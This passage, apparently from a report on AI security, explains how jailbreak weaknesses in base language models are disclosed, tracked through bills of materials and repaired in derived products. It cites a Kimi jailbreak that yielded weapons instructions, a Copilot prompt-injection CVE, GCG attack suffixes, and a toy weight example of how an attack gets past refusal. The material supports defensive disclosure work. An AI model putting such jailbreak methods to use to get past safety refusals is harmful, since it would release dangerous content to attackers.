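A base developer can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, even if it is willing to. Mindgard, a company that helps businesses secure AI systems, got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce dangerous information, including instructions for making weapons. It told Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News reported the case. Mindgard also could not warn every company with a product built on the model, because no complete list of those companies exists.

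For ordinary software, researchers can request a CVE number (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives a known flaw a public identity. Companies then look up which products and versions it affects. Some AI flaws fit this system. In 2025, for example, Microsoft 365 Copilot received a CVE number for a prompt injection that could leak company data, and Microsoft could repair the service itself. A weakness in a base model is harder to describe:

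| | Ordinary software flaw | Weakness in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Usually in identifiable lines of code | Spread across many weights |
| How to confirm it | Run the exploit on the affected version | Measure the share of attempts that work |
| Which products have it | Those that contain the affected version | Unknown until someone tests each derived model |
| How to repair it | Install a corrected version | Retrain or replace the model, then test again |

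It isn't obvious what should get the number. GCG can compute a new suffix whenever a developer blocks an old one, so if each suffix had its own entry, the list would keep growing. A single entry for "this model is vulnerable to GCG" would stay open for years, and Pellworth would learn little from it about its own risk. A useful report would describe the method, the exact models tested, how many attempts worked and how the researchers judged success.

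*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for researchers to report flaws in AI systems. AI companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, the paper also proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect.

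Such a centre could have helped with the Kimi flaw by alerting companies that had registered products built on Moonshot's models. Zou and colleagues were able to tell a few large companies about their attack before publishing it, but a base model may have hundreds of commercial products built on it. The more of their developers the centre warns, the more likely the details are to reach an attacker before the repairs are ready. To reduce this risk, the centre could first send a test that shows whether a product is vulnerable, run it on the companies' behalf, and give the full method only to those that need it.

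### Listing the models inside a product

Companies can't register their base models if they have lost track of them. Software developers already track the components in a program, and their versions, with a list called a bill of materials. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep one for at least their products' main components, though they won't have to publish it. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe AI models.

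A useful entry for Pellworth's assistant would give the base model's name, its exact version and a fingerprint of the file. It would also record the adapter and whether Pellworth or its host had compressed the weights. The image encoder, the search model and the filters each need their own entry, because an attack may target any of them. If Pellworth bought its model from another fine-tuner, it would have to ask that company for the model's earlier history.

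These lists can narrow the search for vulnerable products. If a researcher reports an attack on one version of a base model, an insurer with 40 AI products might find that only three use that version, and test those first. The lists can't show whether the attack still works after fine-tuning. They may also be wrong, and a provenance test, which compares a product's answers with those of possible base models, could help check them.

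A published list would save attackers the trouble of identifying the base, so Pellworth could reasonably give it only to customers and regulators.

### How a fix reaches the products

When the base developer publishes a repaired model, Pellworth's assistant still has the flaw. To remove it, Pellworth has to fine-tune the repaired model on its letters or try to transfer the repair to its existing model.

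The three-weight model shows how a fix to the base model could carry over to Pellworth's assistant. The base had weights (2, −1, 1), and the attack x′ = (0, 1, 0) scored −1, so the model answered. Suppose the base developer adds 1.5 to the second weight. The attack now scores 0.5, and the base refuses. Pellworth's weights were (1.7, −0.8, 1.1), on which the attack scored −0.8. If Pellworth also adds 1.5 to the second weight, its weights become (1.7, 0.7, 1.1). The attack then scores 0.7, and the assistant refuses too.

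Pellworth can calculate such a difference for a real model by subtracting the old base weights from the new ones. But the effects of weight changes in a large network don't simply add up, so the repair may interact with the fine-tuning in ways that nobody can predict without testing. The method also works only if the two versions have the same structure. If the base developer includes the repair only in a new and larger model, Pellworth has to start again from that model.

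Researchers don't yet seem to have measured how long this takes across real products. Fine-tuning a small model and repeating the attack tests may take less than a day, but checking the assistant's ordinary work and getting insurers to approve the change could easily take weeks. A new version of the product may also keep the same base. Cursor released Composer 2.5 two months after Composer 2 and built both from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint.

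Shared tests could shorten the process. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools released on 1 December 2026. The tools combine common definitions of risk with tests and extra training aimed at specific weaknesses. Their developers worked with the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that the Linux Foundation now oversees. If the developers added attacks computed on popular base models, Pellworth could run the same tests before and after a repair and compare its results with those of the base model's developer.

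Attackers also learn from a published repair that older products may still be vulnerable, and they can compute new attacks on the old weights at any time. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to promptly assess and reduce the risk from a new vulnerability. Pellworth can switch off the payment tool in a few minutes, whereas retraining and retesting its assistant would take more than an afternoon.
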